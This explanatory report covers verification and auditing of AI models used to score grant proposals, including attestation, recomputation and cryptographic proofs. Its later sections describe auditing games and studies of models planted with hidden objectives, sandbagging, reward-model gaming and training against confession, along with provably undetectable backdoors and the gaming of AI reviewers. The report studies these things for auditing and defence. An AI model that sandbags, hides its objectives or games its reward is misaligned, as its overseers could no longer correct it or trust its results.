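Scoring each proposal several times is also good practice if the funder declares it. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) ran each proposal through each model five times and averaged the scores, because earlier work had found that averages agree better with human judgements. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) describes up to ten runs per proposal and model, with the wording of the instructions varied. Under a five-run rule, the biologist's score would have been 3.4, the average of 4, 4, 3, 4 and 2.

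Averages are also harder to manipulate. If single scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, the highest of ten is on average 0.77 points above the mean. The highest of ten five-run averages is on average only 0.34 points above it, and the official needs fifty runs to get it.

To close the gap, the foundation has to commit to a run before it knows the score. The submission system would give each application a case number and send it to the applicant with the hash of her file. Before the run, the foundation would enter the case number and the hashes of the cleaned text, model and instructions in the public log. The software in the TEE would not start without a signed receipt for that entry, and would copy the receipt into the record. The log would accept one run per case number, or one declared set of runs. The log has to count the runs because a freshly started TEE has no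 record of earlier sessions. If an entry had no result, the appeal board would know that something was missing.

Parts of this procedure already exist. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), the TEE signs a commitment to the inputs before the computation and includes that commitment when it later signs the output. Researchers also use commitments to hold themselves to rules set in advance. The experimenter in *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) fixed the rules for one series of tests 18 seconds before launching it, and the run's log recorded which version of the rules was used.

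The rule also has to allow retries after a crash. These are mostly harmless if the random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices, is fixed. If the software and hardware are also fixed, a retry should give the same output, so the official gains nothing by repeating the run.

Someone still has to choose the seed. In two of the three studies in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026), which tested Claude Opus 5, the experimenter committed to secret seeds beforehand and revealed them afterwards. This prevents a later swap, but an official with a private copy of the model could try a hundred seeds first and commit to the most convenient one. The foundation should therefore derive the seed from the case number and a public random number drawn after the deadline, so that the official could learn the score early but not choose it.

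Someone who wants a particular score could also try different models or instructions until one produces it. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of how AI review scores drift between model versions, recommends version control for any body that uses such scores. Hatzel and colleagues found that changing the instructions could shift a model's average error by up to about 0.25 points, compared with about 0.02 for a simple rerun. The manifest should therefore list one approved model version and one approved set of instructions for each round.

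These rules also depend on a log that the foundation doesn't write. Zhao (2026) proves this in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* by comparing two histories, one in which the foundation reported every run and one with an extra run that it left out. If the only records are the foundation's own, they are identical in both histories, and no auditor can tell which happened. Signatures don't help, since they protect only the entries that someone made. Zhao cites an experiment in which a hash-chained log kept by an AI agent's own software exposed none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside that software exposed all 28.

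### Secrecy or inspection

Bicakci argues that if the model stays secret, applicants can learn about it only from statistics on who wins funding. But the appeal board then sees only hashes, and would have to trust the foundation's claim that the secret criteria contain no line favouring large universities.

Keeping the reviewing model secret gives less protection if authors can game it without knowing which model it is. Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, used feedback from AI reviewers to revise only the presentation of papers. Scores rose by an average of 1.21 points out of 10 across three models. In a smaller set of papers, the gain was 1.42 points when the model that guided the edits also gave the final score, and 0.88 when a different model scored the papers. Secrecy would therefore have removed a little over a third of the gain. When the two models came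 from different developers, the gain ranged from 0.13 to 0.93 points. Edits made for one conference's criteria also raised scores under two other conferences' criteria.

The edits may have changed the papers' substance. Yang and colleagues gave human judges 30 pairs, and the judges found the scientific content preserved in only 20. The papers' main claims had changed most.

Hatzel and colleagues found a much weaker effect with an open-weight model that both edited and reviewed the papers. After ten rounds of cosmetic edits, 36% of papers scored higher and 22% lower. But when the model reviewed the unedited papers again, 27% scored higher and 28% lower, which suggests that much of the apparent gain was chance. They didn't test whether edits made for one model work on another.

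If the foundation uses an open-weight model, Bicakci's manifest may reveal which one. The manifest is public and contains the hash of the approved weights, so an applicant could hash popular downloadable models until one matched.

A more workable compromise would be to name the open model and seal only the criteria and instructions. The foundation would publish their hash before the call opened and the text itself after the decisions. Applicants could practise on the model but would have to guess what it would be asked. Afterwards, anyone could check the text against the hash and rerun the cases they had access to. Imamura points out, though, that a hash hides its content only if outsiders can't guess that content, and much of a funder's scoring sheet is predictable. The foundation should therefore add a long random string before hashing and publish the string with the text.

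Sealing the criteria works for only one round, because next year's applicants will have read them. The foundation would have to rewrite them for each round, which would make scores harder to compare between years.

If the model must stay secret, Imamura's method is a partial substitute. An auditing program that anyone can inspect runs inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), tests the secret material, and signs the results together with its hash. The foundation could have the program submit matched applications from famous and little-known universities to the model and publish only the difference in scores. Imamura says the method could cover model weights, but the working prototype only runs a security checker on Python code.

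An open model with sealed criteria seems the better choice for a funder that expects appeals. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that much of the gaming would continue under complete secrecy. Complete secrecy would also prevent applicants from testing the model for bias.

### Who keeps the manifest

Every check on the model depends on the manifest. If the foundation alone writes, stores and amends the manifest, it can approve biased criteria and then prove that it applied them. Bicakci recognises this conflict of interest and would prefer an independent custodian, such as a regulator, a standards body or a consortium, but does not specify the arrangements.

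A public log makes later changes visible, but the foundation could still file two manifests before the round and choose afterwards which one applied. The custodian should accept one manifest per round, countersign it before the call opens and hold the sealed criteria. If a security fault forced a change during the round, the custodian would log a new version and list the cases already scored under the old one. A national audit office could do this, but it would need engineers who can confirm that the listed hashes match software they have examined. Otherwise it would only be storing numbers the foundation supplied.

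An attested record cannot make up for a lack of independence elsewhere in the audit. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) proposes grading the auditor, the technical base and the evidence separately, and using the lowest of the three as the overall grade. Evidence that passes every check gets a 3, evidence without attestation a 2 and a provider's unsigned logs a 1. Under this rule, a foundation that audited itself would not get a higher overall grade by using better hardware.

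### Records across several stages

Grant panels rarely decide in one step. The biologist's application might pass through an eligibility screen, a technical review, a check against the funder's priorities and a panel discussion, each with its own model or criteria. Bicakci lists linking evidence across such stages as future work.

The basic method is simple. Each stage includes the hash of the previous record in its own:

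*r*ᵢ = Signᵢ(H(*r*ᵢ₋₁), *x*ᵢ, *m*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ)

Here *r*ᵢ is the signed record of stage *i*, *x*ᵢ the hash of its input, *m*ᵢ the measurement and *y*ᵢ the hash of its output. If someone replaced the technical review after the panel had met, its hash would no longer match the one in the next record. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026), a proposed standard for running models on local devices, links its certificates in the same way. Its certificates also record how heavily the operator compressed the model, which would be worth recording for every stage.

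The links must also connect the right contents. The input to the technical review should be the text that passed the eligibility screen, and the board has to check that its hash is the same in both records. Because the records contain only hashes, a stage can keep its criteria sealed while the board checks the links. The panel discussion has no model to measure, so its record can contain only the hash of the signed minutes.

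The eligibility screen has to produce a signed record for every case number, including those it rejects. Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that AI had rejected half the applications from cybersecurity researchers in one call before any human saw them. If a funder kept records only for applications that reached the panel, the applicants rejected at screening, who have the strongest reason to appeal, would have nothing to check.

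## Can outsiders check a ruling without trusting the chip?

An attested record is only as trustworthy as the chipmaker's key and the custody of the machine. An outsider who doesn't want to rely on either can rerun the model and compare the results, which is called recomputation. Alternatively, the foundation can supply a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical proof that the model produced the filed output, which the outsider can check without running the model.

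Recomputing a ruling needs no special hardware, but the foundation has to disclose the weights, the cleaned text of the application, the instructions and the random seed. If the model is open-weight, the foundation could give these to an auditor who keeps applications confidential. After unsealing the instructions, it could also give each applicant the materials for their own case, and the marine biologist could rerun hers on a rented GPU.

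### Why the same file can produce different reports

Suppose the auditor reruns her application and gets a 3 where the record has a 2. The cause could be fraud or rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can affect the result. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives the example of adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰, which returns 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adding 0.1 returns 0.1.

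Rounding slightly changes the scores a language model gives to possible next tokens. The same token usually still scores highest, but when two are nearly tied, rounding may change which one does, and the rest of the report then builds on that token.

In September 2025, Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab traced the variation in a model's outputs for the same input mainly to batching. Many engineers had blamed the GPU's parallel cores, which can finish in an unpredictable order. In batching, a server handles several users' requests together, and the software splits up its long sums differently depending on how many requests there are. A borderline score could therefore depend on how busy the server was. Even under a rule that fixes the random seed, an official could resubmit an application at busy and quiet times until its score changed.

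Thinking Machines measured the effect by sending the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times to a model with 235 billion weights. The software always chose the most likely token instead of picking at random, but the model still produced 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

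The researchers then rewrote the software so that it splits the sums the same way whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The fix makes the software slower, because a small batch no longer uses the whole GPU. In a test with an 8-billion-weight model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved one. The researchers had not put much effort into optimising the fix. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, an open-source program for running models, adopted the same approach.

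The fix doesn't guarantee the same result on a different type of GPU or software version. An auditor who wants an exact match has to rent the same type of GPU and install the same software versions, so the foundation should list both in its manifest.

### Catching a substituted model despite the noise

An auditor with different equipment needs a test that tolerates small numerical differences. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, describe one that uses the random seed. When a model writes, common software adds random noise to the rating of each possible token and picks the highest total:

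*z*(*t*) = *ℓ*(*t*) + *T* · *g*(*t*)

Here *ℓ*(*t*) is the model's rating of token *t*, *g*(*t*) is noise generated from the seed, and *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how much the noise counts. An auditor who knows the seed can generate the same noise. At each position in the filed report, the auditor computes the totals and measures a gap:

*δ* = *z*(auditor's token) − *z*(filed token)

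The gap is zero if the tokens match and small if rounding decided between two nearly tied tokens. A large gap means the declared model would be unlikely to produce the filed token. The auditor averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the average from honest runs. This is faster than generating the report again, because a model often processes finished text three to five times as fast as it generates text.

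Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on three models with 8 to 30 billion weights. In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. To simulate a provider cutting costs, the researchers compressed the weights to 4 bits each. With the false-alarm rate set at 1%, the method's score for detecting this compression exceeded 0.999 within 300 tokens, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

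Subtler changes took more text to detect. When the researchers compressed only the model's working memory, to 8 bits, the method typically needed 1,000–5,000 tokens to detect the change. With the largest model and a mixture of GPU types, it could not reliably detect a rise in sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.1, but it could after a few thousand tokens when the auditor's equipment matched the provider's.

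A 200-word report contains about 260 tokens, which could be nearly enough to expose a contractor who compressed the model heavily. To find a subtler change, the auditor might have to pool 20 reports. An entirely different model should be easier to catch than a compressed copy of the right one.

An average is poor at revealing a single altered score, because a 4 changed to a 2 is one token among 260. The auditor should check the gap for the score separately. If the declared model rated "4" far above "2", rounding cannot explain the filed 2. If the two were almost tied, the auditor cannot tell an unaltered 2 from an altered one, but the foundation had little reason to rely on the difference anyway.

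Karvonen and colleagues also tested fingerprints of the model's internal values, which the provider saves while the model runs. These exposed the 4-bit copy after two tokens, without a shared seed. But they show only that the text and the internal values match, so an official could pass the check by typing a report by hand, feeding it to the declared model and saving the resulting fingerprints. A review body that wants to detect altered reports needs the seed-based test.

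The auditor should check real rulings as well as sending in test files, because a provider that can recognise the tests could run the declared model for them and a cheaper one for everything else.

### How many rulings to rerun

An auditor need not rerun every case. Suppose that a share *f* of the rulings is false and the auditor reruns *k* of them at random. If a rerun always exposes a false ruling, the chance of catching at least one is

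1 − (1 − *f*)*ᵏ*

If 1% of rulings are false, an auditor who reruns 300 of them has a 95% chance of catching at least one false ruling. For the same chance, the auditor needs only 29 reruns if 10% are false, but about 3,000 if 0.1% are. AAAI-26 paid less than a dollar for each of its AI reviews, so 300 reruns at a similar price would cost less than $300.

The formula treats each rerun as an independent draw. In a round of 1,000 applications with ten falsified rulings, an auditor who reruns 300 different applications has about a 97% chance of catching at least one, slightly better than the formula's 95%. If a rerun exposes a falsified ruling only half the time, the formula's figure falls to about 78%.

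If the auditor tests 300 reports individually with a false-alarm rate of 1%, about three honest reports will fail. If *f* is 1%, the sample also contains about three false reports, so a report that fails has a roughly even chance of being fraudulent. The auditor should therefore rerun each failed case with the batch-size fix on the type of GPU the foundation uses, because an honest report must then match exactly.

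The foundation must not know in advance which cases the auditor will check, so it should log all its records before a public random draw selects the sample.

Random checks are likely to catch a contractor who used the wrong model throughout the round, but unlikely to catch an official who altered one score. If the biologist's result is the only false one in a round of 2,000, then 300 random reruns have a 15% chance of including it. Every applicant should therefore have the right to a rerun of their own case, whether or not the random draw selects it.

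### How a computation becomes a provable statement

Checking a ruling by rerunning the model requires the weights and a machine large enough to run it. Checking a proof requires neither, but the foundation has to do far more work to produce one.

The foundation first converts the model to whole numbers, because proof systems need equations with exact answers and ordinary GPU arithmetic rounds at almost every step. According to Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, existing systems all prove a converted version like this, not the computation a GPU normally performs. The foundation then commits to the converted weights by publishing the top hash of a tree, much as the public log does with its entries.

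Next, the foundation runs the model on the application and records the intermediate values. It writes each step as an equation relating those values. Most steps are multiplications of large grids of numbers (matrices). For functions that are hard to express with additions and multiplications, the foundation proves that each input-output pair appears in a fixed table.

Checking every equation would take as much work as running the model, so proof systems use random tests. Suppose the foundation claims that the product of matrices *A* and *B* is *C*. The auditor picks a random column of numbers *r* and tests whether

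*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*

For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, computing the product the standard way takes a billion multiplications, while this test takes three million. If even one entry of *C* is wrong, a random *r* drawn from a large enough range will almost certainly reveal the error. Modern proof systems extend the idea to a whole model. The foundation commits to all the values before it learns the random numbers, then reveals a few combinations of those values. It derives the random numbers from a hash of its commitments, so anyone can check the proof years later without the foundation's cooperation.

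Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes a system of this kind built at the company MoonMath.ai. It runs fast on a GPU because its numbers wrap around at about 2.1 billion, as the hours on a clock do at 12. But wrapping around can make a false equation hold, just as 11 + 3 = 2 does on a clock. Solberg therefore limits the size of every value and proves that no equation can wrap around. By his analysis, each attempt to cheat has about a one in 10³¹ chance of success.

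Such a proof does not have to hide anything. A zero-knowledge version adds random masks so that the revealed values disclose nothing about the weights. Sable lacks this protection. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights, but an open-weight model's weights are already public.

### What current systems can prove

A few years ago, systems could produce proofs only for small models. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that ZKML, a general-purpose system, took about an hour to produce a proof for a version of GPT-2 with 81 million weights. In 2024, zkLLM, which uses methods designed for language models, took under 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion weights. *zkGPT*, presented in 2025, cut the time for GPT-2 to about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor.

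The largest model with detailed published timings appears to be Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion weights. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes FlashProve, which Anthropic built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. On one H100 GPU, it proves about 110 tokens per second. A proof for 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor checks it in about 20 seconds. The foundation would first need about 39 minutes to commit to the weights.

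Maverick uses only about 17 billion of its 400 billion weights for any one token, so proving its output takes much less computation than it would if the model used them all. Proving has still become much faster on the same model. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with Maverick. At FlashProve's average speed, 1,000 tokens take about nine seconds.

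*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) presents a provable version of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights. The company Attestable says it can prove inference for Google's Gemma 4 31B, but according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, its announcement doesn't name the proof system, so outsiders cannot examine the company's security claims.

FlashProve could not yet prove the biologist's review, because the instructions, her application and the report would all have to fit within its limit of 1,024 tokens, or about 770 words. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that the main benchmark checked only one written token per request. That token could be the review's score, but the proof would then leave out the reasons for it. An optional mode checks every token of a reply under a looser rule.

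Sable is slower but fits a review better. It handles up to 16,384 tokens, or about 12,000 words, and a proof covers every token of the report, the model's stopping point and the use of the agreed seed. With Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion weights, it took 92.5 seconds to prove 4,096 tokens and 398 seconds to prove 16,384 on one GPU. The shorter proof cost about 6 cents and took up 135 megabytes. At the longer length, one GPU would need about nine days for 2,000 applications, or 33 hours for a random sample of 300.

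Proving still takes far more computing than running the model. Solberg found that proving took 41–50 times as long as running the converted model in his own software. Help Net Security reports that FlashProve takes about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model in widely used software, or 94 times as much under the heaviest load tested.

Conversion to whole numbers also changes the model. On ordinary text, Solberg's version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. The loss in ability may be smaller than this suggests, since two newer Qwen models stayed within 1.7 percentage points of their original scores on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics after conversion. Nobody has yet compared the scores a model gives grant applications before and after conversion.

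A funder can't score applications with ordinary software and add proofs only when someone appeals. Ticong reports that none of 192 replies Maverick generated with ordinary arithmetic matched the top choices of FlashProve's converted model at every token. The funder would have to score with the converted model from the start, but it could wait for an appeal before computing the proof if it had kept the file, the instructions and the seed.

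Checking a proof still requires trusting software. Anthropic's team formally proved the security of the FlashProve protocol, but does not promise that its paper, the formal version and the running code all match. An error in the program that checks the proof could cause it to accept a false proof.

### Weaker but cheaper proofs

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check only a small random part of the computation. The foundation would commit to all the model's intermediate values. The auditor would then pick one output value, recompute it from the values that feed into it, pick one of those at random, and repeat the process back to the input. If another model produced the output, some values along this path should not fit the declared weights.

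Preparing such a proof takes milliseconds instead of minutes. But the guarantee is weaker and depends on experiments showing that models that behave differently also differ internally. Anchuri and colleagues tried several ways of forging the intermediate values, and all were detected, but they have not ruled out a cleverer attack. The method also reveals some internal values, which is a problem only if the weights are secret.

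They also describe a way to settle a dispute between two servers when at least one is honest. If the foundation hired two unrelated contractors and they reported different scores, a referee could repeatedly halve the stretch of computation where they disagree until a single step is left to check. A million steps would take about 20 rounds. The method requires exact arithmetic, because rounding would otherwise make two honest contractors disagree.

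### Choosing a method

| | Attestation | Recomputation | Cryptographic proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must the checker trust? | The chipmaker, the measured software and whoever has custody of the machine | The checker's own computer and software | The mathematics and the program that checks the proof |
| What must the foundation disclose? | The signed record and approved hashes | Weights, input, instructions and seed | Input, output and the model's structure; the weights stay secret only if the proof is zero-knowledge |
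| What does it cost? | From almost nothing to nearly 40% of speed | One more run per case checked, plus slower scoring if results must match exactly | Roughly 40–95 times the computing of a normal run |
| What is the largest practical model? | At least 397 billion weights on one server | Any open-weight model the checker can afford to run | With zero knowledge, about 400 billion weights for 1,024 tokens (FlashProve); without it, 32 billion for 16,384 (Sable) |

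Recomputation is the best starting point for a foundation with an open-weight model. It takes far less computation than a proof, and an auditor who can rerun a case can also edit the file and see how the score changes. Attestation is still useful as evidence about the cases nobody reruns.

The whole-number version of a model could help here even if nobody computes a proof. Whole numbers add up to the same total in any order, so an auditor with different GPUs should get exactly the same report, and nobody would have to decide how much difference to tolerate. The foundation would first have to test whether the conversion made the model worse at assessing applications.

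Zero-knowledge proofs make more sense for a funder that insists on keeping its model secret. Anyone with the commitment, the file and the report could then check that the same model scored every application, without seeing its weights.

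## What can inspectors learn from full access to a model?

Even if the foundation could prove that one declared model scored every application, that model might mark down applicants from little-known universities. To find out, inspectors have to examine the model's general tendencies, preferably before it scores anything. How much they can learn depends on what the developer lets them see.

### From text to weights to training data

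An inspector with text-only access can send files to the model and read its answers. This lets them resubmit old applications under another university's name and compare the scores. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least this much access, since the results show how the system behaves in practice, regardless of how it works inside.

Inspectors with text-only access find only the faults they think to test for. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, point out that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still be biased in its underlying reasoning. A model might ignore the university's name but mark down the modest budgets typical of small universities. A developer who knows the tests can also train the model to pass them, and the developer of a closed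 model receives every test that the inspector sends. The inspector also cannot tell whether an answer came from the model or from a filter around it.

An inspector who has the weights can run the model on their own computer as often as they like, without the developer seeing the tests. They can read its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a text. They can also compute gradients, which measure how much the output would change if a given part of the input changed slightly. If an application contains a hundred details that might have affected the score, gradients help the inspector decide which ones to edit first. The inspector can fine-tune the model (train it a little further on new examples), which sometimes brings out abilities it doesn't normally display.

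A developer can allow all this without publishing the weights. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which auditors run any analysis they want but cannot copy the model. This may be the only realistic option for a foundation that uses a closed model. But if the analysis runs on the developer's computers, the developer may be able to see the tests.

A model's weights don't include a list of its training data. An inspector who also has that data can search it, for instance for the test questions used to produce the developer's advertised results. With the training code as well, they can repeat part of the training on altered data and see how the changes affect the model.

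### Searching OLMo's training data

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes all of this for its OLMo models. The training data for one of them, OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton et al., 2025) describes a tool that finds passages in the model's answer that appear word for word in that data. The tool takes about 4.5 seconds for an average answer of 458 tokens.

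The tool is fast because its developers sorted the data in advance. Their index works like an alphabetical list with an entry for every position in the training data, and each entry contains the text from that position onwards. To find the longest match starting at a given word of the answer, the program looks up where the answer from that word onwards would fit in the list. The longest match is at the start of one of the two neighbouring entries, just as the dictionary words that share the most opening letters with a misspelt word are next to where it would go. The program therefore needs only one lookup for each starting word, and it runs the lookups in parallel.

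Many matches are stock phrases, so the program estimates how unusual each one is by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens:

*P* = *p*(*t*₁) × *p*(*t*₂) × … × *p*(*t*ₖ)

Here *p*(*t*) is the share of the training data that consists of token *t*. Long passages with rare words have the lowest values. The program keeps one passage for every 20 tokens of the answer, or 13 for a 260-token report, and fetches up to ten documents for each passage. If an OLMo model wrote that transplanted seagrass rarely survives in polluted water, an inspector could see whether the same words appear in a journal article or only in a forum post.

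Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't show that the document caused the answer. In *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the matches for a short biography of Celine Dion include "performing at a young age and gained", which could come from the biography of almost any singer. The tool also misses paraphrases. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. On passages longer than 15 tokens, it did much worse than a rival method, because each new name interrupted the match. If a model had learned a prejudice against small universities from thousands of differently worded reviews, a search for identical wording would probably not reveal it.

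Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) lists outside studies that it says required a fully open model. Arb Research and several universities used OLMo 3's training data and intermediate versions to show that paraphrased copies of test questions can make models' progress look greater than it is. Other researchers studied demographic bias in clinical uses, how models reason about drug names, and whether models rely on information from after their stated knowledge cutoff.

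Ai2 has an interest in this claim, which is more convincing for some of the studies than for others. Anyone can test a closed model for demographic bias by changing a patient's details, but finding where the bias came from requires the training data. The study of paraphrased test questions needed that data from the start. Its finding matters to a foundation choosing a model because developers advertise their models with results from such tests.

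### Looking for a planted objective

Researchers test inspectors' skill by planting a tendency in a model and asking them to find it without telling them what it is. In an influential 2025 test, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model the hidden objective of earning high scores from the reward model, a program that rates answers during training. They then trained the model not to reveal it. Three of the four teams of inspectors found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

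One technique that worked was the sparse autoencoder, a program that splits activations into features, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams identified the objective by looking at which features were active.

Marks and colleagues also used two techniques that change the format of the input. A chat model normally receives text with markers that show who is speaking. An inspector can have the model write the user's next message instead of the assistant's reply, or continue plain text that has no speaker markers. A model trained to withhold information when writing as the assistant may reveal it in these other formats. Both techniques need only text, but the provider of a closed model can block them by accepting nothing but ordinary chat messages. An inspector who has the weights can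 use both techniques without going through the provider's interface.

The UK AI Security Institute and its partners made the task harder by including innocent models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game with five models. Two sandbagged, meaning they did worse on certain tests than they could have. The other three had odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives. In the first round, the inspectors had 160 hours of work between them and could read the models' activations but not train the models. They missed one sandbagger and accused all three innocent models, so they judged only one model correctly, when random guessing would have got two or three right. In a second round of 80 hours, they could also train the models, and they judged two correctly.

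Training on a single correct example restored the sandbaggers' full performance. However, training sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so an improvement didn't prove sandbagging. Simple deception detectors that read activations gave useful warnings about one sandbagger, but the harmless habits also set them off. Taylor and colleagues had only one team of inspectors and caution that the game cannot establish detection rates. Their results are still a warning to safety committees that rely on test scores when approving a model's release. A committee that can train the model has a better chance of finding out what the model can do, even if it cannot tell whether the model was sandbagging.

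### What the larger benchmarks found

Human inspectors cannot replay an auditing game once they know the answer, so researchers have begun to use AI agents as inspectors. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, one agent, which holds hundreds of conversations in parallel, found seven of ten planted behaviours.

Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI agent investigated each model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58% with the best tool, which had a second AI model write many varied openings for the target model to continue as plain text.

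Tools that read or alter activations helped less. On models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had received the weaker training against confessing, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confessing, they made the agent slightly worse. Sometimes a tool produced a good clue that the agent failed to use. For example, one model wrote programs that memorised the answers to test cases. Its active features pointed to programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about code.

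In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) set a task closer to a review body's. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten listed facts. Each model followed a hidden rule that used between one and four of the facts. An AI agent saw ten decisions and had to predict others. For models that had not learned to give explanations, the agent was right 75% of the time without a tool and 79.7% with the best gradient method. Tools that did not use gradients made no reliable difference, and neither did a method that combined gradients with sparse autoencoders.

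Zhong and colleagues' analysis suggests this is because the gradient methods mostly tracked which facts affected the decision, whereas most of the other tools responded to what the facts were about. Even with access to every weight, an inspector who found that the biologist's university was prominent in the model's activations would therefore know only that the model had registered the name, not whether the name had lowered her score.

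When the models had learned to explain their rules truthfully, asking them for an explanation worked at least as well as any internal tool, but an inspector usually doesn't know in advance whether a model's explanations are truthful.

These results also depend on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Most teams briefly train a finished model on a narrow set of examples, which may leave unusually clear traces. Szablewski and colleagues tested this with harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines in military conversations. Because OLMo's data and training process are public, they could repeat one of its original training stages with some examples altered, which is closer to how a model might pick up a habit by accident. The resulting models were often harder to interpret than those made in the usual way, even though the habit was about equally strong. Existing benchmarks may therefore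 make the tools look better than they are.

Models with planted behaviours may also make some tools look worse than they are. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that narrow training can damage a model's general abilities, and that one common method of reading activations worked better on less damaged models. The researchers also built models with planted medical biases, including one towards lower doses for Asian patients. An AI inspector's success at finding these biases also varied with how well the training had preserved the original model. A foundation looking for bias in its own model can't simply subtract a safety margin from a published success rate. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether tools that help to find planted behaviours would also help with naturally occurring ones.

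Inspection tools can be faulty. Some inspectors use a second language model, trained to describe the inspected model's activations in words. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that further training can leave such a model unable to name particular concepts. If its description doesn't mention universities, for example, the inspector has to test whether it was able to mention them.

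### Faults that no feasible test can find

Better tools would not reveal every fault. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that someone who trains a model for a client can plant a fault that the client cannot feasibly detect. The model behaves normally on ordinary inputs, but anyone with a secret key can make a tiny change to an input and get the output they want. In the paper's example, a bank hires an outside company to train a loan-approval model, and the company could then sell applicants small changes to their details that guarantee approval.

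The result has two versions. The first covers any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories), but assumes that the inspector can only send inputs and see outputs. In the second, no feasible test can distinguish the faulty model from an honestly trained one, even when the inspector has the weights and the training data. The proof of this stronger version covers only certain simple types of model, not large language models. It also assumes that some mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, and that the trainer controls the random numbers used in training.

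The theorem therefore means that a clean inspection report cannot in general rule out deliberate tampering by whoever trained the model. A few rounds of further training may not remove a planted fault either, as Goldwasser and colleagues show for one type. The theorem doesn't show that a particular language model has a fault, or that every fault in one would be undetectable.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, identifies a large class of faults that lack this protection. Suppose an attacker can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples, and uses them to teach it to respond differently when an input meets a secret condition. If the model learns the condition from those examples, a defender with as many labelled examples could use the same training to learn it too. The attacker could not prevent this by choosing a condition too hard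 for the defender to learn in this way, because the model would not learn it either.

The argument depends on the defender already having examples that trigger the fault, and getting them may be the hardest part. Published training data could help, since it should contain the attacker's examples if it is complete. An inspector of OLMo would still have to find them among 3.2 billion documents.

### Proving where the weights came from

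If inspecting the finished model cannot rule out tampering, inspectors can instead check how the developer made it. Publishing the data and code doesn't prove that the developer used them to produce the published weights. A developer could leave out some of the data or add an undisclosed round of training. Repeating the full training run would be expensive, and even a faithful repeat would usually produce different weights.

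An inspector could use OLMo's intermediate versions to partly check its training. They could start from one version, run the published code on the published data up to the point of the next version, and compare the resulting weights with that version's. Rounding would normally prevent an exact match, as it can when an auditor reruns a ruling, so a small alteration might go unnoticed.

Hardware can provide evidence during training. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes AICert, a prototype built by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, and the company Mithril Security. AICert uses a trusted platform module, a security chip found in most servers, to measure the machine's software. It then produces a certificate that ties hashes of the training instructions and data to the resulting weights. An inspector who has the data can check it against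 the certificate.

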